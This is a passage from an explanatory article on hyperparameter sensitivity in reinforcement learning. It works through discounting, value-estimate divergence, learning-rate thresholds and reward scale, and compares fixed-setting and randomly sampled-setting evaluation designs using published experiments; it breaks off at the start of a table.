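# Hyperparameter robustness in reinforcement learning: repeated runs at standard settings and random hyperparameter sampling

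## Replicas, hyperparameters and the two ways of running a comparison

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Before training starts, someone has to set values called hyperparameters, such as how large a correction the program makes after each error. The program's final score can depend heavily on these values. Hyperparameter robustness is the degree to which a program keeps its performance when they change.

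Hyperparameter robustness matters most when researchers compare programs. If a new program beats an old one, its design may be better, or the hyperparameter values may simply have suited it. Researchers run such comparisons in two main ways. They train each program many times, either with one standard set of values or with new values drawn at random for each run.

### How an agent learns from reward

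Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state, such as the screen of a video game, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end such as "game over", and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it.

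The return is often discounted, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. A reward that is *k* steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts as $0.99^{15} = 0.86$ for an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 for one that needs 17, so a faster route gives a higher return. The agent looks ahead roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

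A value estimate is a prediction of return. $V(s)$ is the return the agent expects from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return it expects if it first takes action $a$ there. The agent improves these predictions as it goes, with a rule such as

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $r$ is the reward it has just received, $s'$ is the state it has landed in and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the agent values its current state at 0.5, receives nothing, and lands in a state it values at 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new evidence puts the old state at 0.792. With $\eta = 0.1$, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to about 0.53. Two hyperparameters already sit in this one line.

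An agent with good estimates of $Q$ needs no separate policy, since it can take the action with the highest estimate. Other agents adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turns out better than expected. This requires an expected outcome to compare against, so most of these agents also learn a value estimate. In these actor-critic agents, the actor is the policy, the critic is the value estimate, and the advantage is the difference between the actual and expected outcomes. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent both the actor and the critic, and the agent learns by changing the networks' weights.

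Four algorithms recur in the experiments on hyperparameters:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and learns from random samples of its stored experience.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of an actor-critic agent in parallel, and all of them update the same networks. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it.
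- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is an actor-critic method that collects a batch of experience, makes several passes over it, and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, say 20%, in one round. It comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still takes it as background.
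- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and aims to "succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible", as Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues put it in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018).

SAC uses a random policy because an agent that settles early on one way of acting may never discover a better one. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and a bonus for entropy keeps the agent exploring. In A3C and PPO this bonus is a small extra term, while in SAC it is part of the goal, with a weight called the temperature. The temperature was originally a hyperparameter, as *SACn* (2025) recounts, and a poor value could ruin performance. Haarnoja and colleagues replaced the fixed value with a rule that adjusts the temperature during training, and found that this removed most of the need to tune SAC for each task.

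### Hyperparameters, settings and agent configurations

Schulman and colleagues used the values below for PPO. They come from simulated robot tasks, except for the entropy coefficient, which comes from Atari video games.

| Hyperparameter | What it controls | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Size of each correction to the network's weights | 0.0003 |
| Discount factor | How much later rewards count | 0.99 |
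| Entropy coefficient | Weight of the bonus for varied actions | 0.01 |
| Batch size | Steps of experience behind each correction | 64 |
| Network size | Layers, and units in each layer | Two hidden layers of 64 units |

Typical values differ between families of tasks. Schulman and colleagues used no entropy bonus on the robot tasks, and on Atari they used a batch of 256 and a learning rate that fell from 0.00025 to zero. The choice of values can also greatly affect performance. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) gave PPO a policy network with layers of 400 and 300 units instead of 64 and 64, and its average return on a simulated hopping robot fell from 2,790 to 61.

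The discount factor needs special care because it can be part of both the agent and the score. Many tasks don't specify a discount, and the agent uses one only because it helps it learn. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend scoring such agents on the undiscounted return. Otherwise, changing the discount factor changes the performance measure as well as the agent.

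A setting, which some papers call a configuration, is one complete assignment of values to all the hyperparameters. The standard setting is the default one, which researchers take from a software library, a published paper or their own earlier tuning. An agent configuration is the design under comparison, apart from its hyperparameter values. It includes the algorithm variant, the network architecture and any additional training objective. The experimenter partly decides what counts as a hyperparameter. For example, network size is a hyperparameter in a test of a new training objective, but part of the agent configuration in a test of whether larger networks learn better.

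### What a training run produces

A training run yields a learning curve, which plots return against the number of steps the agent has taken. Patterson and colleagues show one for an agent in a small maze. The curve starts just under 0.2 because the agent reached the goal early by luck. It then stays at zero during a very long second episode and ends between 0.84 and 0.86, which means the agent reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps. Patterson and colleagues prefer steps to episodes on the horizontal axis because an agent that wanders for 9,999 steps in its first episode has had far more practice than one that finished in 100.

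To compare algorithms, researchers usually reduce each run to one of two numbers. The final return averages the last stretch of training, for instance the last 100 episodes. The area under the curve (AUC) sums or averages the return over all of training, so it rewards fast learning as well as good results at the end. The choice of measure can change which algorithm wins. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C (a variant of A3C) and ACER, an actor-critic method that reuses stored experience, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when scored by average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when scored by the last 100 episodes.

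One training run is weak evidence because chance affects it in at least two ways. The network starts from random weights, and the agent's random actions and any randomness in the environment determine what experience it gets. A seed is the number that starts the random number generator and so fixes these choices. A replica is one independent training run of an agent configuration. Two replicas with the same configuration but different seeds can produce very different results.

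Three statistics describe a group of replicas:

- The standard deviation says how far individual replicas typically lie from their average. For scores $M_1, \dots, M_n$ with mean $\bar M$, it is $\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\sum (M_i - \bar M)^2/(n-1)}$.
- The standard error, $\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, says how far the average of *n* replicas typically lies from the true average, the one that endless replicas would give.
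- A 95% confidence interval is a range around the average. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true average.

The usual formula for the interval is $\bar M \pm t\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$. The multiplier $t$ is 4.303 for three replicas, 2.262 for ten and close to 1.96 for a thousand, so small experiments have wider intervals both because $t$ is larger and because $n$ is smaller. The formula assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve. When they do not, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw $n$ scores from their results with replacement, compute the average, repeat this perhaps 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of those averages.

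Adding replicas shrinks the standard error and the confidence interval towards zero, while the standard deviation approaches the true spread of the agents' performance. Readers often confuse these two kinds of measure. A narrow band around a learning curve may mean only that the average is known precisely, even if individual agents vary widely. The average can also misrepresent a typical agent. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely result for a single agent was about −450, and a minority reached −250.

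### Fully specified algorithms and open ones

A replica has a value for every hyperparameter, but an algorithm may not, so claims like "PPO beats DQN" are ambiguous. Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm fully specified if all its hyperparameters have values, and unspecified if some or all are left open. In their analogy from animal research, a replica is like an individual rat, a fully specified algorithm is like a subspecies such as the common laboratory rat, and an unspecified algorithm is like the species. Even many tests on laboratory rats do not establish that a result holds for the whole species.

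Patterson and colleagues credit the idea to *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which uses the term "complete". An algorithm is complete on an environment if it requires no input except basic facts about that environment, such as the number of available actions. The two terms are not quite synonyms, because an algorithm can be made complete either by filling in every value or by adding a rule that chooses the values. The simplest such rule is a random draw from stated ranges. For example, "PPO" alone is too vague to test, but adding "with the learning rate drawn at random between these limits" makes it a definite procedure that anyone can run on a new task.

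Jordan and colleagues want complete definitions because published scores often leave out the tuning behind them. In the common practice they call tune-and-report, a researcher searches for the best setting on a task, runs that setting with several seeds and publishes only those last runs. As an extreme case, they imagine an algorithm that counts every weight of its policy as a hyperparameter. A long enough search would find the perfect policy, and the algorithm would look superb without having learned anything. Real tuning does the same thing to a lesser degree, since a search over learning rates extracts information about the task that the published score does not account for.

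A fixed setting can still be useful. Patterson and colleagues accept default settings for comparing two software packages as they come, but warn that the defaults probably suit the few simulated tasks on which the developers chose them.

### Two designs, two questions

In the fixed-setting design, all replicas of an agent configuration share one setting, usually the standard one, and differ only in their seeds. In the sampled-setting design, each replica, or each small group of replicas, gets its own setting, drawn at random from stated ranges.

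The two ways of running a comparison can disagree. In an invented example, agents A and B have one hyperparameter, the learning rate, with a standard value of 0.0003. Each rate has enough replicas for luck to average out.

| Learning rate | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.0003 (standard) | 100 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 30 | 85 |
| Average | 56.7 | 88.3 |

With the fixed-setting design, A beats B by 100 to 90. A also has the best single score in the table, so a researcher who tuned both agents, or already knew the right rate for each, would choose A too. With the sampled-setting design, where the three rates are equally likely, B wins by 88.3 to 56.7. Both results are correct, because the first compares the agents at a rate of 0.0003 and the second compares their average scores when the right rate is unknown. A is much more sensitive to the rate, with a standard deviation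 of 37.9 across the three rates, compared with 2.9 for B.

Suppose someone moves to a new task and gives probability *p* to the agents behaving there as they do at 0.0003 in the table, with the remainder split evenly between the other two rows. A's expected score is then $100p + 35(1-p)$ and B's is $90p + 87.5(1-p)$, so A comes out ahead only if *p* exceeds 0.84. The sampled-setting design also has a weakness here, because its result depends on the sampling ranges. A researcher who sampled only very close to 0.0003 would find A ahead again.

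Either design can mislead if it is set up badly. If the library's default had been 0.0001, the fixed-setting design would have favoured B by 90 to 40. The sampled-setting design needs many draws, because a few can easily miss the good region or land in it by luck. With one replica at each of the three rates, the 95% interval for A's average would run from −37 to 151.

Published work sometimes mixes the two. Mnih and colleagues used one fixed setting for their main comparison on 57 Atari games, after tuning on six of them. But in their graph of learning speed on five games, each DQN curve averages five seeds at a fixed setting, while each A3C curve averages the best five of 50 runs with learning rates drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01. Some of the gap between the curves may therefore come from comparing ordinary performance at one setting with the top tenth of a random search.

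## Why reinforcement learning results depend on hyperparameters

In the invented comparison, agent A lost 70% of its score when its learning rate rose from 0.0003 to 0.001. Real agents sometimes lose more. This sensitivity has several causes, which tend to amplify one another.

### The agent makes its own training data

A supervised learning program learns from a fixed set of examples, such as labeled photographs. A poor learning rate may make it slower or less accurate, but it doesn't change the examples. A reinforcement learning agent collects its examples by acting, and Patterson and colleagues point out that the quality of those examples depends on what the agent has already learned.

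An early difference in an agent's policy changes the data it learns from later. For example, when an agent is learning to make a simulated robot walk, one oversized update early in training can leave it with a policy that falls over immediately. Every episode then ends after a few steps, so the next batch of experience consists almost entirely of falls. The agent can learn which falls are slightly better, but it has no examples of walking to learn from. With a smaller learning rate, it might have stayed upright, gathered longer episodes and improved on them.

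The bad policy can still earn some reward. In Swimmer, a simulated task in which a jointed body should swim forward, Henderson and colleagues found that an agent can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. An agent that settles into this behaviour mostly collects data about flailing. At default settings, PPO averaged 107 on the task, while its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) averaged 214.

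Agents that learn from stored experience, such as DQN and SAC, have a related problem because their memory holds the actions of older policies. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting overfitting, in which a value network can predict well on the stored data but badly in situations the newest policy reaches.

### Value estimates learn from other value estimates

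The label on a photograph does not depend on the program's opinion of it. A value estimate has no such label. The agent moves $V(s)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, and $V(s')$ is itself an estimate. For an agent that learns $Q$ with a neural network, Rybkin and colleagues write the error that training reduces as

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \bar Q(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

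where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $a'$ is the policy's action in the next state, and $\bar Q$ is a separate network that supplies the targets, usually an older copy of the same one. The copy keeps the target still for a while, but it inherits the network's mistakes.

A small textbook example shows how a mistake can grow. Suppose the network has a single weight $w$, and it values state 1 at $w$ and state 2 at $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is 0. When the agent moves from state 1 to state 2, it pulls its estimate for state 1 towards $\gamma \cdot 2w$:

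$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(2\gamma w - w) = w\,\bigl(1 + \eta(2\gamma - 1)\bigr)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the weight grows by 9.8% per update and reaches 107 times its original size after 50 updates. The two states share a weight, so each update that raises the estimate for state 1 also raises the estimate for state 2, which is the next target. With $\gamma$ below 0.5, the weight would shrink.

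The mix of data matters too. If the episode always ends after state 2, an update there pulls $2w$ towards 0 and cuts the weight by 40%. An agent that alternates the two kinds of update reaches the right answer, but if it makes six updates at state 1 for every one at state 2, the weight grows without limit. Whether the weight converges therefore depends jointly on the discount factor, the learning rate and the contents of the memory.

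Even when value estimates stay bounded, their targets keep changing as the policy improves. After many updates, a value network can become worse at fitting new targets, which researchers call plasticity loss. Rybkin and colleagues found that higher learning rates produced larger network weights, which earlier work had linked to plasticity loss.

### Learning rates have sharp thresholds

The simplest possible learning problem has one weight, $w$, whose best value is 0. Gradient descent, the standard training method, corrects the weight in proportion to its distance from the best value:

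$$w \leftarrow w - \eta w = (1-\eta)\,w$$

Starting from $w = 1$, three learning rates give these results:

| Updates | $\eta = 0.1$ | $\eta = 1.9$ | $\eta = 2.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.729 | −0.729 | −1.331 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 117 |

At a learning rate of 1.9, the weight overshoots zero on every update but lands closer each time, approaching zero exactly as fast as at 0.1. At 2.1, it lands further away each time. The threshold is exactly 2, and a researcher who tried 0.1, 1 and 1.9 would see no sign of it. At very small rates, the weight shrinks slowly instead of diverging. At $\eta = 0.001$, it is still 0.95 after 50 updates.

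The threshold depends on the problem. If the error rises $c$ times as steeply, the update becomes $w \leftarrow w - \eta c w$ and the threshold falls to $2/c$, so with $c = 10$ any rate above 0.2 diverges. In a neural network the steepness differs between tasks, weights and stages of training, and nobody knows it in advance. Supervised learning has thresholds too, but a reinforcement learning agent that briefly crosses one may also ruin its next batch of data, and lowering the rate afterwards may not restore its performance.

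### The discount factor sets a horizon

Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the agent's horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000. A reward of 1 that lies 500 steps away counts as 0.007 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.61 at $\gamma = 0.999$. With the lower value, the agent has almost no reason to take an action whose reward comes only after 500 steps.

Errors in the targets add up over a long horizon. If every target is too high by a small amount $\epsilon$, the value estimate ends up too high by $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A target error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1 at $\gamma = 0.999$. In a task whose only reward is a 1 at the end, an error of 1 is as large as the largest possible true value. The best discount factor is therefore a compromise that depends on how long actions take to affect the reward and how accurate the value network is.

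### Reward scale changes two things at once

Game designers and simulator authors choose the units of reward more or less arbitrarily. Without an entropy bonus, multiplying every reward by 10 does not change the best policy, but it does change learning. The errors in the value estimates become ten times as large, and so do the updates that plain gradient descent makes. Many optimisers rescale their updates, which offsets part of this, but the network still has to produce outputs ten times as large.

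With an entropy bonus, the scale changes the goal too. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, define the value that SAC maximises in a way that puts reward and entropy in one sum:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(r_t + \alpha H_t\right)\right]$$

Here $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the temperature. Suppose a one-step task has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The policy that maximises this sum picks the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\alpha})$, which is 73% at $\alpha = 1$. Multiplying the rewards by 10 while keeping $\alpha$ fixed raises the probability to 99.995%, so the policy almost stops exploring. Dividing them by 10 lowers it to 52.5%, so the policy acts almost at random. A temperature that suits one task can be useless on another, which is why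 Haarnoja and colleagues made SAC adjust it automatically.

Henderson and colleagues tested how reward scale, a constant that multiplies every reward, affects DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic method whose policy gives one fixed action per state. DDPG has no entropy bonus, so reward scale can affect it only through the value estimates. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, DDPG failed to learn when the scale was below 0.01. Published work had often used 0.1, but 1 or 10 often did well in their tests. The effect also changed when they added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. In one simulated humanoid task, rewards can reach the millions before any scaling.

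### Why hyperparameters interact

Most of these effects depend on more than one hyperparameter. The learning rate that makes the two-state example diverge depends on the discount factor, and the right temperature depends on the reward scale. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. DQN has 16 hyperparameters, which form 120 possible pairs, and its successor Rainbow has 25, which form 300.

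PPO's score on Hopper fell from 2,790 to 61 with a larger policy network, probably because network size interacts with other hyperparameters. Henderson and colleagues measured how far each update moved the policy using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They found that updates were on average 33.52 times as large with the larger network, and suggest that such a network may need a different learning rate or clipping limit. The score of 61 is weak evidence that large networks are bad for PPO, because they changed one hyperparameter at a time and so ran the larger network with the smaller network's other settings.

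Rybkin and colleagues trained SAC and two related algorithms on 12 tasks, searching over the learning rate, the batch size and the updates-to-data ratio, which is the number of training updates per step of new experience. As the ratio rose, the best learning rate and batch size both fell, roughly along power laws. Their explanation is that more updates expose the network to the same stored data more often, which a smaller batch offsets, while a smaller learning rate protects the network's ability to fit later targets.

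A common practice is to tune hyperparameters at one updates-to-data ratio and keep the same values at every other ratio. In a test where the tuning was done at a ratio of 2, the fitted rule gave better results than this practice at other ratios, and its advantage grew as the ratio increased. So at least some interactions between hyperparameters are predictable, though the rule covers only three hyperparameters and one family of algorithms. A comparison that raises the updates-to-data ratio and leaves everything else at the defaults will still make the higher ratio look worse than it is.

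### How one setting can both succeed and fail

The same feedback explains why two replicas with identical hyperparameters can get very different scores. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per episode of finding the goal and explores for 20 episodes before its policy settles. Its chance of finding the goal is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Agents that find it learn the task and score 100, and the other 36% score about 0. The average is 64, a score that no agent gets. If a hyperparameter cuts exploration to 10 episodes, only 40% of agents succeed, but the scores for success and failure stay the same.

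Real score distributions often have this shape. The scores of the DQN agents that Patterson and colleagues trained on Mountain Car formed two groups, and on PuddleWorld, another small navigation task, about 5% of their DQN runs did very badly. Agents failed in different ways. In Lunar Lander, some flew off into space until the episode timed out. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

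Hyperparameters affect how often this happens. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) plotted DQN's scores from 250 runs per setting and found that the shape of the distribution changed with both the learning rate and the task. Some distributions had two peaks, and others had a long tail of failures. *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes* (2023) examined DQN, SAC and PPO on one task each. Roughly 40% to 80% of settings, depending on the algorithm and the stage of training, produced a distribution of returns with more than one peak. The good settings also shifted a great deal during training, so one that works well early may work poorly later.

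The spread of results also depends partly on the algorithm. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the distributions of results from 100 runs per algorithm. On Mountain Car, the distribution for Q-learning, the method underlying DQN, had two peaks. With SBEED, a sizeable share of runs often never did better than random play. QRC, a version of Q-learning with an added correction term, consistently had narrow distributions. A better algorithm design can therefore avoid two-peaked results.

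In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), agents trained on a large mixed set of equations either "escaped" or stalled. At least 85% of the problems the stalled agents solved belonged to the class that was easiest in training, and on new problems these agents repeated short cycles of actions. The best remedy was a rule that steered training towards problems on which the agent was making progress. With this rule, 6 of 8 runs escaped.

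### Henderson and colleagues' experiments

Much of the field's concern about hyperparameters goes back to the 2017 experiments by Henderson and colleagues. They tested four actor-critic or policy-based algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and HalfCheetah. They started from default settings, changed one hyperparameter at a time, and trained each configuration with five random seeds for two million steps per seed. The next table gives the average final return for two sizes of policy network.

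| Algorithm | Hopper, 64 and 64 units | Hopper, 400 and 300 units | HalfCheetah, 64 and 64 units | HalfCheetah, 400 and 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,828 | 2,909 | 205 | −155 |
| PPO | 2,790 | 61 | 2,201 | −1,180 |
| DDPG | 1,632 | 1,419 | 4,198 | 5,579 |
| ACKTR | 1,608 | 2,577 | 2,691 | 2,653 |

PPO far outperformed ACKTR on Hopper with the small policy network but did much worse than ACKTR with the large one. The large network also severely hurt PPO's performance on HalfCheetah, though it seems to have helped DDPG there. Changing the value network had little effect on PPO's return on Hopper (2,790 against 2,704), but it reduced ACKTR's from 1,930 to 152.

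With only five seeds, not every gap in the table reflects a real difference. PPO's collapses are many times larger than their standard errors, but DDPG's drop on Hopper, from 1,632 to 1,419, is smaller than the standard error of either number. In a separate test, two groups of five seeds at the same setting produced clearly different learning curves, so gaps of a few hundred points may be due to chance.

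Henderson and colleagues also compared codebases. They ran three published implementations of TRPO with the same network and the same listed hyperparameters:

| TRPO implementation | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |

The Baselines version of TRPO had the highest score on Hopper and the lowest on HalfCheetah. DDPG scores also varied by implementation, with three averaging 4,198, 2,771 and 1,573 on HalfCheetah. The implementations differed in details that papers often omit, such as the optimiser for the value estimate. These details act as unlisted hyperparameters, so a researcher who compares a new algorithm with somebody else's TRPO has unknowingly chosen values for them.

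Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular PPO implementations on 56 Atari games, with five agents per game and near-identical hyperparameters. Three implementations beat a professional human player in 50% of their runs, and the other two did so in under 15%. The three better implementations still differed significantly in nine games, partly because one of them, Baselines, allowed longer episodes. On the game Atlantis, Baselines scored about 2.09 million, while the other two scored 0.88 and 0.95 million. With the same episode limit as the others, it scored 0.85 million. Matching the limit removed the significant differences in three of the nine games.

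They also repeated an older study that recommended hyperparameter values for DDPG on HalfCheetah, using a different DDPG implementation. Their results supported the recommended batch size, but the recommended network only matched a smaller one. The older study also advised leaving rewards unscaled, but all three scales they tried did about equally well. A recommended value may therefore be good only for the implementation it was tuned on.

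### Recent measurements

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) report a small experiment in *SoK*, their review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity. A PPO agent defends a simulated company network of 13 computers against an intruder and loses points for every compromised machine, so the best possible score is zero. They started with a learning rate of 0.0003, a discount factor of 0.99 and a clipping limit of 0.2, then changed each in turn and trained 20 agents per setting for 2.5 million steps.

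Changing a single hyperparameter drastically changed performance. The default agents and those with a different clipping limit had levelled off by the end of training. The agents with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving, and their results varied more from run to run. Some of the difference in final scores may therefore come from differences in learning speed and would shrink with longer training, but that doesn't help someone limited to 2.5 million steps.

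McFadden and colleagues warn that an agent at the top of the 95% confidence band would give a false picture of its hyperparameter setting. The risk is greater than the band suggests, because with 20 agents the band reaches only about 0.47 standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of individual agents score above the band. Yet 21 of the 66 papers reported no hyperparameters, and another 24 reported only some.

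The size of the effect depends on the task. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that the learning rate and the discount factor were the most influential hyperparameters its algorithms shared. Results on HalfCheetah were highly sensitive to them, while results on InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task, were stable across most of their ranges. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that most algorithms are sensitive mainly to one to three hyperparameters, which often differ between tasks.

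*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that performance is often due mostly to hyperparameter settings rather than an algorithm's mathematical properties. More recent experiments by Kleuker and colleagues support a weaker claim. They ran SAC, six variants of it, PPO and PQN (a relative of DQN that needs no stored experience) at randomly sampled settings on 14 tasks, about 27,000 runs in all. To test how well settings transfer between tasks, they found the setting with the best average on all tasks but one and scored it on the remaining task. On the tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, PPO kept less than half of the score it reached with the best setting for each task, while the best SAC variant kept about 75%.

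That variant also outperformed every other algorithm across the whole range of sampled settings on these tasks, so algorithm design still mattered when the hyperparameters varied. On tasks with discrete actions, such as simple video games, no variant was clearly better than SAC at keeping its score. The experiment may exaggerate PPO's loss, because Kleuker and colleagues centred the ranges on a setting tuned for SAC and took the best score on each task from many noisy ones, which makes the starting point look higher than it is.

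## Repeating one standard setting

Since scores move so much with the hyperparameters, the simplest way to compare two agents is to hold the hyperparameters still.

### The procedure and what it estimates

The fixed-setting design has four steps:

1. Choose a setting $h_0$. Agent configurations that share a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, usually share its value too.
2. Train $n$ replicas of each agent configuration at $h_0$, each with its own seed.
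3. Reduce every replica to one score, such as its final return or AUC, and average the scores for each agent configuration.
4. Subtract one average from the other and put a confidence interval around the difference.

Let $\mu_A(h)$ be the average score that endless replicas of agent A would reach at setting $h$. The design estimates

$$\Delta(h_0) = \mu_A(h_0) - \mu_B(h_0)$$

Adding replicas narrows the interval around $\Delta(h_0)$ but gives no information about the difference at any other setting. In the invented comparison, for example, agent A wins at a learning rate of 0.0003 but loses at the rates on either side.

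A narrow interval can look more conclusive than it is. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) trained five agents on a simulated road, with 50 seeds each. Each agent decides when to move a red light between three queues of cars, and one pattern of moves makes the traffic permanently worse. A DQN agent that sees the last four observations averaged 46.1, with an interval from 45.3 to 46.9. The best agent that had to work out the pattern for itself averaged 64.2.

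The DQN agent's four observations gave it enough memory to do much better. Corazza and colleagues also searched for fixed cycles of actions that a controller could follow with the same four observations, and the best one scores 63.2. The agent's learning rate, its network size or something deeper in the algorithm may have limited its score, and running another 50 seeds at the same setting would not show which.

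### Where standard settings come from

Step 1 takes a line to describe and can decide the result. Standard settings have three common origins, and each can favour one side.

Library defaults tend to suit the tasks on which developers chose them, and they differ between libraries. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* gives an example from Atari games in which the player has several lives. By default, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end the episode when the player loses a life, while Dopamine and Gymnasium end it when the game is over. This choice has a large effect on DQN's scores, so a researcher who runs a new agent in one library and copies the baseline's score from another may be measuring the difference between the libraries.

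The hyperparameter values in a baseline's own paper suited the tasks and training length that its designers cared about, but they can be poor elsewhere. DQN's original paper used the RMSProp optimiser, and later work improved DQN significantly just by switching to a newer one, Adam. Anyone who copies the original settings is comparing against a weaker DQN than necessary.

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, describe a case where hyperparameter tuning changed a published result. Rainbow was the leading Atari agent on the standard benchmark of 200 million frames. A new agent, SimPLe, beat it on a benchmark of only 400,000 frames, which SimPLe's designers had proposed. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, and the tuned version, Data Efficient Rainbow (DER), beat SimPLe.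 DER uses the same algorithm as Rainbow but, among other changes, updates its network after every step instead of every fourth. Obando-Ceron and colleagues point out that DER may in turn be too closely tuned to the short benchmark.

Researchers often tune hyperparameters on three to five games and then run the agent on the full set. If the tuning games are also in the final comparison, the tuned agent has an advantage on them. Even if they aren't, a few games may not represent the others well.

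The most serious problem arises when researchers tune the new agent and leave the baseline at its defaults. Suppose the two agents are identical, and their average scores across plausible settings follow a bell curve with mean 70 and standard deviation 10. The baseline runs at a typical default and scores 70. The new agent's designer tries ten settings and keeps the best, which on average scores about 85. The comparison then shows a 15-point improvement even though the agents are the same.

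Fresh seeds remove selection bias, the part of a winning score that came from lucky runs, but they do not remove this gap. The chosen setting really is 15 points better than the default, and the baseline would gain just as much from the same search. Patterson and colleagues count careless treatment of hyperparameters among the leading causes of bias in the field, and warn that defaults are "certainly not always fair".

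The bias can also run the other way. A new design that inherits the baseline's values may need different ones, as PPO with a larger network probably did. Two agents with nominally the same settings can also learn at different rates. In the traffic task, the agent that had to discover the harmful pattern surprisingly led a similar agent that knew it from the start by 1.7 points over the first 100,000 steps. Corazza and colleagues traced part of the lead to a side effect of their method, which resets its learning rates to high values whenever it revises its guess about the pattern. When they reset the other agent's learning rates once, its score rose by 1.0 or 1.2 points, depending on when they did it.

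### Whether a good setting carries over

A result at a fixed setting would be more useful if settings that work well in one case usually worked well in others. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this with about 108,000 training runs. They varied 12 hyperparameters around their defaults for two agents, DER and the DQN variant DrQ(ε), on 26 Atari games, with five seeds per setting. They trained for either 400,000 or 40 million frames and checked whether the ranking of each hyperparameter's values stayed the same across agents, training lengths and games.

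Their summary measure is the tuning hyperparameter consistency (THC) score. For a hyperparameter with $m$ candidate values, let $r(v)$ be the rank of value $v$ in one experiment. Then

$$\text{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v}\frac{\max r(v) - \min r(v)}{m-1}$$

where the maximum and minimum run over the experiments being compared. A score of 0 means the ranking never changes. In one of their worked examples, three values have ranks that vary by 2, 1 and 2 places across five games. Dividing by 2 gives 1, 0.5 and 1, and the THC is 0.83. Values whose confidence intervals overlap get an averaged rank, so that small random differences count for less.

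Good values mostly carried over between the two agents, with every THC score below 0.5. This was the easiest test, since both agents descend from Q-learning and made the same number of updates in the same games. Between the two lengths of training, good values mostly did not carry over:

| Hyperparameter | At 400,000 frames | At 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
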